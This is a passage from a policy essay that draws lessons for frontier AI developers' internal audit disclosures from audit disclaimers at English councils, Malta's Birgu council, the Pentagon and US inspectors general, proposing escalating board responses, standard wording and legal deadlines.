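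EY concentrated its early recovery work on the councils most likely to recover, while continuing to scrutinise value for money where the public interest was greatest. This is a reasonable way to restore as many clean opinions as possible, but an AI developer should be careful about copying it. The controls with the worst records may be the most dangerous, and auditors who started with the easy units could leave those controls until last.

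### What American inspectors general disclose

US law gives inspectors general two ways to tell Congress that they lack capacity. Their twice-yearly reports must describe any attempt by their department to restrict their work through the budget. If the president's proposed budget would substantially inhibit their work, they can also say so in comments sent to Congress with it.

An AI developer could copy the second route by letting its chief audit executive attach a comment to management's proposed audit budget. The board would then see any objection before it voted.

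Neither route guarantees that the public will hear about each audit an office drops. The Treasury's inspector general, who puts legally required audits first, could meet every legal duty while postponing work on cyber threats or AI.

Funding cuts can also disrupt the publication of completed audits. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the inspectors general, and Oversight.gov, the easiest place for the public to find their reports, went offline for a time.

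### Whether disclaimers lose their force

A disclaimer is supposed to alarm people. If an organisation gets one every year, or if nearly half of a sector does, readers may stop noticing. Managers may then decide that accepting a disclaimer is less trouble than fixing the problem.

Auditors have been unable to give an opinion on the accounts of Birgu, a local council in Malta, for at least 12 years in a row, according to The Shift News' *Birgu’s accounts in a mess for 12 years running* (2026). The latest audit found that the council had counted €70,540 of EU money from earlier years as income for 2025. Malta's Auditor General called the situation untenable.

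Birgu's disclaimers stood out. Of the 60 local government audit reports that Malta's National Audit Office received, only two were disclaimers, and 32 were qualified. Birgu still didn't recover. This suggests that keeping disclaimers rare isn't enough to make them effective, and that an organisation can live with public criticism for a long time if it faces no other consequences.

The Pentagon has failed to get a clean audit opinion for nine years in a row, according to UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense. Twelve parts of the department did get clean opinions, one more than the year before. By February 2027, the department expects clean opinions to cover 56% of its assets and more than 90% of its liabilities, and it is aiming for a clean opinion for the whole department in 2028.

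Those forecasts are the Pentagon's own, but outsiders can check them. The number of clean opinions could fall even if the accounts improved, because the department also plans to reduce its separate financial statements from 25 to eight. An AI developer that merged several auditable units into one would create the same problem.

The UK government deliberately softened the effect of disclaimers in England by saying it expected lenders and ratings agencies to take the exceptional context into account. This was fair to a well-run council whose auditor had run out of time. PSAA helps readers a little by counting deadline-related disclaimers separately from other disclaimers, of which there were only two for 2024/25. But the deadline-related category can include both a council that kept poor records and one whose auditors were short of staff.

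So the worry is justified, but it is a weak argument against disclaimers. Auditors who couldn't disclaim would have to delay their opinion or give one the evidence didn't support, and either would leave readers worse off. A twelfth disclaimer is still accurate, but it has no consequence.

An AI developer could face greater consequences with each missed audit. In the first year, the board might explain the gap and set a date for closing it. If the gap remained in the second, the board could restrict the activity that the control protects. Each statement should also say how many years the gap has lasted and why, since a refusal of access calls for a different response from a vacancy in the audit team.

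The board should decide separately whether to impose the restriction. If a disclaimer triggered it automatically, the auditors would be under pressure to find the evidence sufficient.

### What AI developers could copy

| | Council accounts in England | Council internal audit | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Legal duty to publish the accounts with the auditor's opinion | Annual opinion goes to the audit committee, whose papers are normally public | No general duty to publish internal audit coverage |
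| Standard wording | Four forms of opinion | Grades vary between bodies | None |
| Named responsible officer | The council's chief finance officer | Head of internal audit | Varies; safety frameworks mostly name managers |
| Follow-up date | The next legal deadline | The next annual plan and report | Whatever date the developer chooses |

A developer could adopt the last two rows immediately by naming the executive who must close each gap and saying when it will next update the public. That executive should not be the chief audit executive, who has to stay independent. Councils have a similar division. EY makes the chief finance officer responsible for leading the recovery and audit committees responsible for overseeing it.

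Developers would have to agree on standard wording, or a regulator would have to impose it. Standard wording would matter most in the first few years, when readers have no earlier statements to compare. Without it, "limited assurance" could mean a brief audit at one developer and a dangerous control at another. Even CIPFA, with a single profession and hundreds of similar organisations to work with, found no common definitions in use.

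Only a law can reliably make the less forthcoming developers publish, and the English case suggests that the law should set a firm deadline. English councils and their auditors had delayed publication for years while they tried to finish the audits. With a deadline, a developer would have to publish whatever its auditors had established by then and state what they had not. An annual deadline might suit the statement as a whole, but a developer that releases several major models a year should update the entries for evaluations and safeguards more often.

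Meeting an audit deadline also requires enough auditors. If evaluators are still scarce when the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028, some of the first audits could end in disclaimers or rest on too little evidence. Lawmakers would do well to decide beforehand who will investigate a second disclaimer in a row. For councils, the Local Audit Office can now do this when ministers ask.
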